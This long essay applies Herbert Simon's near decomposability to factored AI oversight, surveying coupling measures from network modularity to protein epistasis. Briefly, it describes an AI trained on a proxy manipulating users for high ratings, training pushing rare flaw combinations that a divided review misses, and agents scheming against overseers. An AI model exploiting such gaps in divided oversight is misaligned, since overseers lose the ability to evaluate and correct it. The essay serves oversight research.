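# Near decomposability and the tasks that matter for AI alignment

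## What near decomposability is and why AI oversight depends on it

A system or task is nearly decomposable when the elements within each of its parts interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. The economist Herbert Simon used this idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain how people can understand things as complicated as a cell or a company. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because many plans for supervising capable AI systems assume that hard judgments are nearly decomposable.

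When an AI system delivers a design for a city's transit network, or a research project with hundreds of pages of supporting material, a person has to judge whether the work is good. Developers also use such judgments to train the system, so a judge who cannot follow the work ends up rewarding whatever looks good. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do them nor take in enough of the situation to judge an AI that does. Economic policy is one of its examples. A judge could wait several years and look at economic growth, but the AI would then get feedback very slowly. A quick substitute, such as user-reported satisfaction, gives the AI an incentive to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

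The proposed remedy is factored oversight, which means supervising an AI's work by dividing its evaluation into subtasks that weaker judges can check, then recombining their answers into an answer to the whole. The judges may be people or AI models weaker than the one under supervision, and each works on a subtask without seeing the whole task. Whether this works depends on how much the parts of the judgment depend on one another, which is the kind of question Simon's account addresses.

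### Rooms, cubicles and heat

Simon's main illustration is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures differ widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within any one room are at almost the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a good deal from each other. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

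A matrix, or square table of numbers, describes the process: its entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Listing the cubicles room by room puts the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε (epsilon). Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable. If ε were zero, the rooms would be independent systems.

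A small case, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, has two rooms of two cubicles each. The rates are per hour.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | – | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | – |

Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 10 and 30 degrees and those in room B at 40 and 60. The temperature gap within each room decays at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1 per hour, so it falls from 20 degrees to about 0.13 after five hours. The gap between the two room averages starts at 30 degrees and decays at only 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per hour. It is still about 27 degrees after five hours and takes about ten days to fall to a quarter of a degree.

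Simon sums up the behaviour of such systems in two propositions, that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and that it depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. In the small case, room A settles to its own average during the first hours almost as if room B did not exist. Later, A's average depends on B only through B's average, so cubicles at 40 and 60 degrees have the same effect as two cubicles at 50. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

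The mathematics came a year earlier, when Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, represented a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, restates the result for a matrix of probabilities repeatedly multiplied by itself. The rows inside each diagonal block become practically identical after fairly few multiplications, before the blocks settle into fixed proportions to each other. The description is an approximation, and Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related its accuracy to the maximum coupling between the subsystems. Coupling is the degree to which the state of one part depends on another part. For a task, it is the degree to which the right answer to one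 part depends on another, and researchers have several formal ways to measure it.

Simon's second proposition matters more for oversight than the first. Judges of separate parts usually need to know something about each other's parts, so it matters whether a summary is enough. The limited information that passes between two parts is their interface. Suppose two engineers each check half of a set of calculations. If one half is in metres and the other in feet, the whole is wrong although each half is consistent. The coupling is strong, but one engineer only has to tell the other which unit they used. Watson and Pollack make this point in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, against the common assumption that modules (groups of elements tied closely to each other and loosely to everything else) must be nearly irrelevant to one another. A car's engine is complicated inside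 and has a comparatively simple connection to the rest of the car, but it can't do its job without that connection.

### The watchmakers and the clicking safe

Simon's best-known illustration of how much effort a good division can save is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Phone calls keep interrupting both men. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and whenever he puts an unfinished one down, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and finally joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

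If the chance of an interruption is 0.01 each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts without a break with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora completes a ten-part assembly about nine times in ten, so Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. He also loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, roughly 100 parts against Hora's five. But Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the final one), and Tempus only one. Tempus should therefore take roughly 3,600 times as long per watch (20,000 × 20 ÷ 111). Simon puts the figure at about 4,000.

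That figure is about twice too high. The mathematician JoAnne Growney, in *Planning for Interruptions*, derived the exact expected time T for a job of s stable subtasks that each need U uninterrupted units of time:

T = (s / p) × [1 / (1 − p)^U − 1]

With p = 0.01, the formula gives Tempus 2,316,000 time units per watch and Hora 1,174, a ratio of almost 2,000. Simon's ratio is about twice as large because his shortcut counts five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, when nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. His argument does not depend on this factor of two. Growney's other point matters more in practice. The parable leaves out the time Hora spent designing watches that could be divided into subassemblies. In a further example, she takes a job of 100 time units with a 5% chance of interruption per unit. If each additional subtask takes a tenth of a unit to set up, 50 subtasks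 is the best of the divisions she compares. If each takes ten units, the best number under her formula is fewer than ten.

Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries the 100^10 combinations blindly can expect to go through half of them, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 trials each, and open the safe after about 500 trials.

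Both safes have the same ten dials, but only on the second does a dial give a sign as soon as it is set correctly. Ten burglars who took one dial each on the first safe would gain nothing from splitting the work, because none of them could tell when to stop turning. Hora gets a similar sign from his subassemblies, because a finished one holds together when he puts it down. Splitting a task helps only if it is possible to tell that a part is right without seeing the rest.

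Watson and Pollack point out that both examples are tidier than the systems Simon wanted to explain. Neither watchmaker has to search for anything, since both already know how a watch goes together. The dials of the clicking safe are completely separate from one another, so the safe is fully decomposable. They propose an intermediate case, a lock on which each dial clicks at several positions but only one of those is correct. With n clicking positions per dial, n^10 combinations remain after listening to every dial. That is 59,049 combinations for n = 3, which would take a long time to try but is feasible, and ten billion for n = 10.

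This in-between lock is probably the better model of AI oversight. A reviewer who sees one step of a long argument can often say that the step is plausible, which narrows the possibilities. But whether it is correct may still depend on what the same word means in another step, or on which data were discarded earlier. A click then shows only that the part could be right, and somebody still has to test the combinations.

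### How often systems have the property

Simon called near decomposability "a rather strong property for a matrix to possess", and wrote that only a vanishingly small share of all imaginable systems have it. The share depends on ε, because fewer systems qualify when a closer approximation is required. Yet he found nearly decomposable systems throughout the natural and social world, in molecules, organisms, firms and markets.

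Simon explains this with the example of the watchmakers. A complex thing forms far faster from stable intermediate pieces than it does if it must come together all at once. So among the possible complex forms, the ones built of parts within parts "have the time to evolve". Four decades later, in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) returned to the question for multicelled organisms and argued that, under ordinary mutation and natural selection, nearly decomposable ones gain fitness faster than others.

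Simon himself raised a less comfortable explanation. Some complex systems might lack this structure and largely escape notice because working out their behaviour would exceed human memory and powers of calculation. He thought the evolutionary account was at least half the truth and left the rest open. Even his favourable cases had exceptions. The flows of goods between industries make an economy look nearly decomposable, except for consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors.

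None of this gives much reason to be confident that an overseer can split a particular judgment into parts. The evolutionary argument covers things that grew out of stable pieces, whereas a question such as "is this AI system safe to release?" comes from what the overseer needs to know. Its parts may be as tightly coupled as those of any matrix that Simon set aside as untypical. One has to examine each kind of judgment to find out whether it can be split.

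### Where factored oversight came from

Two research proposals of 2018 brought divided judgment into AI training. (Debate, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge, dates from the same year.)

Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, starts with a human expert and a question too hard for the expert to answer alone. The expert breaks it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the AI model in training, and uses the replies to compose an answer. The model then learns to predict the team's answer in a single step. At first the model replies at random and the expert does all the work. In each later round the expert works with copies of the improved model, and the team can answer slightly harder questions. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the expert, although no team that large is ever assembled. *Factored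 Cognition*, from the research organisation Ought, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes and another 100 copies. Ought later ran experiments in which human workers did tasks divided in a similar way.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduces recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an AI's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the AI trains on the predictions. The recursive version is for work that the user cannot evaluate unaided. Assistants that the user has already trained on narrower tasks help to evaluate the next, more capable AI. For an AI that writes fantasy novels, one assistant might summarise the plot while others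 check the grammar or report on how the characters develop. For an AI that writes research papers, the assistants would review whether it ran the experiments correctly and whether the paper is novel, clear and faithful to its results. Each assistant's job has to be simpler and narrower than the job under evaluation. The paper leaves open whether small mistakes by the assistants grow into larger ones as each AI helps to evaluate the next.

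### Solving, checking and recombining

Iterated amplification divides the work of answering a question, while recursive reward modelling divides the work of evaluating an existing answer. People discussing factored oversight often conflate three claims that can be true or false separately: that people or models can solve a task in parts, that they can check a solution in parts, and that someone can combine the partial answers into a correct verdict on the whole.

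The training method that Christiano and colleagues propose only requires that dividing a problem into parts helps somewhat. If ten copies of the model together do 10% better than one copy alone, the model has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues grant that dividing an interesting problem is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole, which the trained model remains free to do. They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned these almost as fast as it did from the true answers, but a hand-written program split the problems. They say the results are no evidence on whether humans can split real tasks.

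For real tasks they cite human organisations, which often outperform individuals. This is reasonable support for cooperation in general, but weaker support for dividing work among people who each see only a fragment of it. Simon remarked that the formal hierarchy of an organisation exists only on paper, and that the people in it have many dealings outside the lines of authority. Those dealings may be part of what makes a firm more capable than its members, and a scheme of isolated subtasks removes them.

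A solution can sometimes be checked in parts even when it can't be found that way. Leike and colleagues mention the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but once one is proposed, one checker can confirm that each leg exists while another confirms that the trip visits every point once. Conversely, several programmers can each write part of a program, and every part can pass inspection even though the parts do harm when they run together.

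Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The assumption is plausible, but it concerns the total effort, not whether that effort can be divided. A reader can judge in a weekend a novel that took three years to write, but nobody could judge it after reading only one chapter. They warn that a divided evaluation must also cover every aspect of the outcome, because an AI in training may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one assistant propose the division and another look for omissions. This helps with forgotten aspects, but it is less clear that it helps when the problem lies in how two listed aspects interact.

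A smaller question is not necessarily easier. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a judge who must decide how relevant an experiment on one model, used as a test specimen, is to whether a new AI agent is scheming against its overseers. Experts may disagree even about this single subtask. Splitting a task is still useful as long as people judge each subtask more reliably than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also treats it as unsettled which tasks divide usefully, and adds that dividing a task may lose what the overseer wanted to know.

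The claim that answers to subquestions can be recombined gets the least attention. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two transit designs, with separate subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk, each of which divides further. They note that combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and they hope the model will learn these from watching the expert combine answers. Facts can also be lost at this step. Suppose one design is cheap because all its lines share a single tunnel. The judge of costs reports a large saving, and the judge of risks reports a moderate hazard that a second tunnel would remove. Both are right, but neither mentions that the second tunnel would use up the saving. To catch this, the person combining the reports needs to know where the saving came from, a detail the division was meant to spare them. Simon noticed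 the same loss when people put information into outlines, where facts that link details under different headings have no place and tend to disappear.

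## How coupling between parts is measured

In Simon's example of a building divided into cubicles, thermometers can measure the rate of heat flow between cubicles, so Simon could write the coupling in a matrix. Nobody has a matrix like this for a research project or a safety review. Researchers measure how strongly the parts of a system or task depend on each other in four main ways: they count links, follow chains of links, divide up the variation in an outcome, or test whether a search that changes one part at a time can succeed. A task that looks impossible to split on one measure can be easy to split on another.

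### Network modularity

Modularity treats a system as a network of nodes with links between them, and scores a proposed division of the nodes into groups:

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L_c is the number of links inside group c, and d_c is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of links it has. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share that would lie there on average if the links were placed at random while every node kept its degree.

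Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total. Each triangle has three internal links, and its nodes have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which add up to a d_c of 7. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, and Q is 0.357. Treating all six nodes as one group gives a Q of zero.

The division with the highest Q is not always the right one. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy arranged 30 groups of five nodes in a ring, with every node linked to all the others in its group and a single link connecting each group to the next. The natural division into 30 modules scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises Q would return 15 modules. With only 20 such groups, their formulas give the natural division the higher score, 0.859 to 0.855, even though the groups and the links between neighbours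 are the same. Q compares each group with the whole network, so whether two parts count as separate depends on how much else the network contains. Modules with fewer than about √(m/2) internal links can be merged in this way even when they are as distinct as the groups in the ring.

Networks with no real structure can also have a high Q. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, studies networks in which chance alone decides which nodes are linked. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance of a link between any two, such a network can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 links inside each, compared with about eight in a random division. This gives a Q of roughly 0.49, though Fortunato and Barthélemy mention 0.3 to 0.4 as the level above which Q usually indicates real modules. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that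 some have a high Q by chance. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that a network's Q is meaningful only in comparison with that of a random network.

Peixoto (2021) takes the criticism further, arguing that people should generally not use descriptive methods, such as maximising Q, to draw conclusions about how a network came to have its structure. Peixoto's test is whether the result would be just as useful if the network turned out to be completely random. A descriptive method passes this test when the aim is only to share out computing jobs among processors so that few messages pass between them, because a division that works by chance saves just as many messages. Anyone claiming to have found the network's real modules needs a method that fits a statistical model and weighs the evidence for it. *Community detection in networks* (Newman, 2016) showed that maximising a generalised form of Q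 is equivalent to fitting one such model, in which all the groups are statistically alike. The method therefore has a sound basis when the groups really are alike, but it can fail when they differ. In an example from Fortunato and Barthélemy with two groups of 20 nodes and two of five, the highest Q merges the two small groups.

If an overseer only wants to divide a long report among reviewers so that they need few messages, a good modularity score (Q) is enough, as it is when dividing jobs among processors. But if the overseer wants to conclude that the reviewers' verdicts are independent, that is a claim about the report itself, and a high Q is weak evidence for it.

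### Design structure matrices and propagation cost

Q does not measure the direction of links or any effect that travels through several of them. In a technical design, part A may depend on part B without B depending on A, and a change to one part may force changes several steps away. Engineers record such dependencies in a design structure matrix. In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014) give each file of a program one row and one column, and mark the cell in row i and column j if file i depends on file j.

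Propagation cost is the share of marked cells once the indirect dependencies have marks too:

propagation cost = (number of pairs i, j where i depends on j directly or indirectly) / n²

where n is the number of elements. The three authors had already used matrices of this kind to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser, in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006).

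In a chain of three elements, A depends on B and B depends on C, so A indirectly depends on C. Each element counts as depending on itself.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the nine cells have a mark, so the propagation cost is 0.67. The column for C shows that a change to C can reach all three elements, whereas a change to A affects only A.

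*A Design Structure Matrix Approach for Measuring Co-Change-Modularity of Software Products* (Benkoczi, Gaur and colleagues, 2018) points out that propagation cost is a coarse measure. A chain of five elements has four links and fills 15 of 25 cells, which gives a propagation cost of 60%. A system in which each of the five elements depends directly on all the later ones has ten links but fills the same number of cells. If the last element of the chain also depends on the first, that one extra link fills all 25 cells and raises the propagation cost to 100%.

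That jump is partly justified. Baldwin and colleagues describe four components that share a limited space, so enlarging one leaves less room for the others. Each designer's choice can force another to revise theirs, over several rounds, and no designer can finish first. But a trivial link back to the start adds as much to the propagation cost as a serious one. Benkoczi and colleagues reduce the jump by giving longer paths less weight. A path of two links counts half as much as a direct link, and a path of three links counts a sixth. The chain then scores 29.6, the chain with the extra link 36.9, and the densely linked system 56.7.

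Weighting dependencies cannot account for any that nobody recorded. Two files can depend on each other without any visible call between them, so Benkoczi and colleagues use the history of which files programmers changed together. A divided evaluation would also have an unrecorded dependency if two reports shared an assumption that neither stated.

### Main effects and interaction effects

Neither measure so far shows how much one part matters to the result. When a task ends in a number, such as a grade or a failure rate, statisticians can divide the variation in that number among the factors behind it. The method is called functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance. For independent inputs it writes the outcome as a sum:

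f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

The first term, f₀, is the average outcome. Each f_i is a main effect, which is the average outcome for a given value of x_i, taken over all the other factors, minus f₀. The f_ij terms are interaction effects, the part of the outcome that depends on two factors together and not on either alone. Further terms cover groups of three or more factors. The variances of all these terms add up to the variance of the outcome, and each term's share is its Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

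Three simple rules show the range. Each has two inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Rule | Outcome for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Total variance | Variance from main effects | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3/16 | 2/16 | 67% |
| Exclusive-or (1 only if the inputs differ) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0% |

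For AND, the average outcome is 1/2 when the first input is 1 and 0 when it is 0. These averages are 1/4 above and below the overall mean, so the first input's main effect has a variance of 1/16. The second input contributes the same amount, and the remaining 1/16 is interaction. For exclusive-or, the average outcome is 1/2 whatever the first input is, so knowing one input does not help predict the result.

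These shares depend on both the rule and how often each input value occurs. For an AND of ten fair inputs, main effects account for only 1% of the variance. If each input is 1 with 99% probability, they account for 96%. A review with ten requirements, each of which systems nearly always meet, will therefore look almost perfectly additive, even though a system that fails any one of them fails the review.

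An additive model, which uses only main effects, can also fit well overall and still miss the one combination that matters. Suppose a reviewer grades AI systems on eight independent criteria worth one point each, and systems meet each criterion half the time. There are also two independent faults, each present in one system in 100. Either fault alone has no effect on the grade, but the two together lower it by ten points. An additive model then explains 99.5% of the variance in the grades. For the one system in 10,000 that has both faults, it predicts a loss of 0.2 points instead of ten. A test on a few hundred systems would almost certainly miss this error, because it would be very unlikely to include a system with both faults.

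The problem gets worse if the overseer trains an AI on the additive score, because the AI loses almost no points for having both faults. If having both helps it score well on the other criteria, training can make a one-in-10,000 combination common. The 99.5% figure doesn't account for this, because it was an average over systems whose faults arose by chance.

When the inputs are correlated, their variances no longer add up this simply, and there is no single correct way to divide the output's variance among them. Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. The area of a rectangle is its length times its width, which involves an interaction, but the logarithm of the area is just the sum of the logarithms of the length and width.

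A task can be split even when its parts interact. Suppose the answer to a question is yes exactly when one of two obscure historical claims is true and the other is false. Two historians can each investigate one claim, and a clerk who knows the rule can combine their findings. The task splits perfectly, although its main effects are zero. But it doesn't work to score each half and add the scores, or to infer from the final answers which historian was right.

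### Searching block by block

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, which *The Origins of Order* (1993) sets out, describes how coupling affects a search for good combinations. A configuration has N components, each in state 0 or 1, and its fitness is the average of their contributions:

F(x) = (1/N) Σ f_i(x_i and the states of K other components)

Every possible value of every f_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The searcher changes one component at a time and keeps any change that raises F.

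If K is zero, each component's best state does not depend on the others, as with Simon's clicking safe, and the search always reaches the best configuration. If K is N − 1, changing one component redraws all the contributions, and a configuration is better than all N of its neighbours with probability 1/(N + 1). With ten components, about 93 of the 1,024 configurations (1,024 ÷ 11) are therefore local optima, which no single change can improve. The search stops at the first one it reaches.

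A searcher who can change several components at once can escape some of these traps. Marengo and Dosi, in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, worked out when this is enough to find the best configuration. Their decomposition scheme is a set of blocks that together cover all the components. At each step, the searcher changes components within one block and keeps the result if the whole configuration improves. The scheme decomposes the problem if this search can reach the best configuration from every starting point.

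In one example, three components have eight configurations, ranked from best to worst as 100, 010, 110, 011, 001, 000, 111 and 101. A search that changes one component at a time, accepting only improvements, has two local optima, 100 and 010. From 001 or 011, it always ends at 010, the second-best configuration. If one person controls the first two components together and another controls the third, the search reaches 100 from every starting point, because 010 and 100 differ only in the first two components. With any other pairing, the search can still get stuck at 010.

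The same example shows how a divided review can fail without any reviewer making a mistake. If three reviewers each examine one component of 010, each will correctly report that changing that component alone would not improve the whole.

The two successful blocks are not independent, either. The best setting for the first two components is 10 when the third is 0, and 01 when the third is 1. The scheme works because the two people can keep taking turns. If the search starts at 011 and the person with the first two components goes first, that person can't improve anything. The other person then switches the third component to 0, and the search moves from 010 to 100 only when the first person looks again. Two reviewers who each reported once, in that order, would have stopped at 010, the second-best answer.

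Some problems have no useful blocks. If the best and second-best configurations differ in every component, a search that reaches the second-best one can improve it only by changing every component at once. When Marengo and Dosi generated random NK problems with 12 components, even small values of K usually required blocks of 12 components or just under. A little coupling was enough to require such large blocks if it was spread across the whole problem. They also caution that K is an unreliable guide to decomposability, because some problems with a high K are highly decomposable.

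Accepting a good answer instead of the best one makes much smaller blocks possible. In the simulations, reducing the largest block by one component halves the expected search time. On a 12-component problem that no scheme could decompose, a search with single-component blocks was ahead for the first 180 steps and then got stuck, while the undivided search took more than 3,000 steps to reach the best configuration. An overseer short of time might reasonably prefer the divided search if a good answer is enough, but it is a poor choice if the purpose of the review is to find one serious flaw.

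To find the right blocks, Marengo and Dosi start with single-component blocks, test whether the best configuration is reachable from every other one, and merge blocks where it is not. This procedure needs a complete ranking of the configurations, so anyone who can run it already knows the best one. They note that computing the best division is harder than solving the original problem. In practice, people group the components they believe interact most. They can also describe the problem differently, which sometimes removes the difficulty. For example, exclusive-or depends entirely on the interaction between its two inputs when they are recorded separately, but involves no interaction when a single item records whether they match.

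### Measuring language-model tasks

One way around this circle is to read the couplings off the statement of the task before anyone has solved it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, do this for tasks that they can write as a set of variables with constraints on them. They draw a graph in which two variables have a link if they appear in the same constraint. Then they look for a tree decomposition, which sorts the variables into overlapping groups called bags and arranges the bags in a tree. Every constraint must fit inside some bag, and the bags that contain any given variable must be connected in the tree. The treewidth of the graph is

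tw(G) = (size of the largest bag) − 1

for the decomposition that keeps the largest bag as small as possible.

If the nodes of the two triangles are numbered 1 to 6 and the connecting link runs from 3 to 4, the bags {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} satisfy the conditions, and the treewidth is 2. If each node is a true-or-false variable, a solver can check 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 combinations within the bags instead of 64 for the whole network. It then only has to make sure neighbouring bags agree about nodes 3 and 4. Adding more triangles to the chain leaves the treewidth at 2, so treewidth doesn't share modularity's dependence on network size. *REDSearcher* (2026), a framework for AI agents that answer long search questions, uses treewidth as a stand-in for the working memory a question requires.

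Zhou and colleagues explain the idea with a scheduling task. Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. She and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. An assistant who sees only Charlie's half of the task might book him for the afternoon, which would make Bob's meeting impossible. The two halves share one variable, the time at which Alice is busy.

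Zhou and colleagues tested the method on SAT-Bench, a set of logic puzzles in story form. At each step the model saw only the conditions in the same bag as the one it had violated, instead of all of them. The share of puzzles completed rose from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B. Both models date from 2024, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a structural measure picked out useful subtasks. But they acknowledge that an ordinary constraint solver can do these puzzles directly, and that many practical tasks are too ambiguous to write down fully as constraints. Judging whether a research project is good is one such task. Treewidth also counts every constraint equally, whether it rules out one combination or nearly all of them.

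For tasks without a list of constraints, the easy alternative is to have a language model estimate the coupling. *AdaptOrch* (2026), a system that assigns work to several AI agents, prompts a model to divide a task and rate each dependency between subtasks as none, weak, strong or critical. If the agents' results can't be combined, the system adjusts the ratings and tries again. This method works for any task that someone can describe in words. But the model rates the dependencies before anyone has done the work, and Marengo and Dosi give good reason to doubt that such guesses are reliable for hard problems.

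Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, focus on the message that one worker passes to the next. Let M be everything the first worker has seen and done, m the message, X the second worker's instructions and Y the correct result for the second subtask. The information lost is

Δ(m) = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

where I(M; Y | X) is the amount that M reveals about Y to someone who already has X. The length of the shortest message for which Δ is zero measures how hard it is to separate the two subtasks. This puts a number on the interface between them.

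They then compared two ways of working through the same sequence of subtasks. In one, a single agent could see the full record of the work. In the other, separate workers each received only a message from the worker before them. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, when messages replaced the full record.

| Benchmark | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
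| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | An object's place and state | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Product details and browsing history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact identifiers, times and earlier outputs | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner (hard constraints) | Consistency across the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

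The models are ordered from weakest to strongest. Isolation helped every model when a short message was enough, because the workers had less irrelevant text to distract them. The strongest model gained least, and isolation made it much worse on the itineraries. Its gain on ALFWorld was measured against a single agent that had to follow the planned subtasks. When that agent could choose its own approach, it succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the separate workers. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by reading the tasks and did not measure the shortest sufficient messages, so the results support the general idea more than the formula.

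In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model the same trade-off for an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The agent's error rate rises as its record of past steps grows. Starting a fresh agent with a summary resets the record, but each handoff risks losing information. With their illustrative numbers, a single agent checks 20 transactions without error 57% of the time, while four agents checking five each do so 71% of the time. If the risk at each handoff were five times as high, the four agents' success rate would fall to 56%, just below the single agent's. If the error rate did not rise with the length of the record, splitting the work would never help.

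They also tried a real ledger task. From measurements of the error rate and the handoff loss, they predicted that splitting the task would start to help at about ten transactions. It did help at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the success rates were within nine percentage points of the prediction. They ran nothing shorter than 20, so they did not test the crossover. Still, it is encouraging that someone can measure a handoff loss and use it to predict whether a division will work. Most alignment judgments, though, have no equivalent of the ledger's correct balance to measure against.

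### Four questions for each case

No single number from these methods settles whether a judgment can be split. Taken together, they suggest four questions to ask of any case:

1. Can someone judge a part alone, and tell that it is right and not merely plausible?
2. Does the answer to one part change how someone should judge another?
3. If it does, does that influence fit in a short message?
4. Is the recombination rule known?

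The question about two historical claims divides well by every test, because each historian can work alone, neither finding affects the other, and the clerk knows the rule. The ledger divides nearly as well. Each balance affects the next step, but a short summary can carry it forward. In the three-component problem, the best choice for one block depends on the other. A single digit is enough to convey what each person needs to know, but the two people have to exchange digits more than once.

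The comparison of transit designs from the previous section is harder. One sentence about the shared tunnel would connect the cost and risk reports, but neither judge has a reason to send it because neither knows what the other is working on. The rule for combining the reports is also unknown, since it depends on value judgments.

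## Proteins, gene networks and trained neural networks

Selection or training, rather than a designer, shaped the boundaries between the parts of a protein, a living cell or a trained neural network, so researchers have to find out by experiment which parts depend on which. Biologists have done this by measuring millions of combinations, a scale no one has attempted for human judgments. They still disagree about how much coupling they found, partly because the answer depends on how they measure it.

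### Interactions inside a protein

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids, and their order determines what the protein does. A mutation swaps one amino acid for another. If the effect of each swap depended on every other position in the chain, we could only learn what a sequence does by making and testing it. Biologists call this dependence epistasis, which is the same thing as an interaction effect.

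In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reanalysed 20 datasets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other proteins. For each dataset, experimenters had varied 3 to 16 positions and measured at least 40% of the possible combinations, which numbered from 32 to 160,000. Park and colleagues fitted models to some of the measurements and tested them on the rest. Main effects alone explained a median of 91% of the variance in function. Adding pairwise interactions raised the median to 96%, and no dataset fell below 92%. Three-way interactions added at most four percentage points.

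The coupling that did exist was concentrated in a few positions. In a green fluorescent protein, pairwise interactions accounted for 38% of the variance. Five of the 13 varied positions, packed around the part that emits light, accounted for most of the coupling, and nine of the ten possible pairs among them interacted.

Several earlier studies had reported extensive high-order interactions. Park and colleagues attribute these findings to the choice of reference sequence and measurement scale. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024), a critical reply, illustrates the choice of reference sequence with a four-variant example, in which two positions each have two possible amino acids and only one combination works.

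| Variant | AB | aB | Ab | ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same four measurements can be described in three ways. If AB is the starting point, neither mutation does anything alone but the two together switch the protein on, so the whole effect is interaction. If ab is the starting point, either mutation alone destroys the function, so both have large effects of their own. Averaged over all four variants, main effects explain 67% of the variance, because the measurements follow the AND rule from the previous section.

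Park and colleagues use the averages. When they instead built models from one reference sequence and its nearest mutants, the models explained a median of less than 20% of the variance among more distant mutants. This is partly due to noise, because each interaction is then calculated by adding and subtracting single measurements, and their errors accumulate. Dupic and colleagues, who had produced several of the original datasets, answer that most of the original studies instead fitted their models by regression, which also averages over many variants. With two amino acids per position, regression gives the same predictions as the new method. The reply is convincing on this point, but a disagreement remains about what the numbers mean. An antibody evolving from a particular ancestor is affected by the interactions around that ancestor, even if they differ from the average over all sequences.

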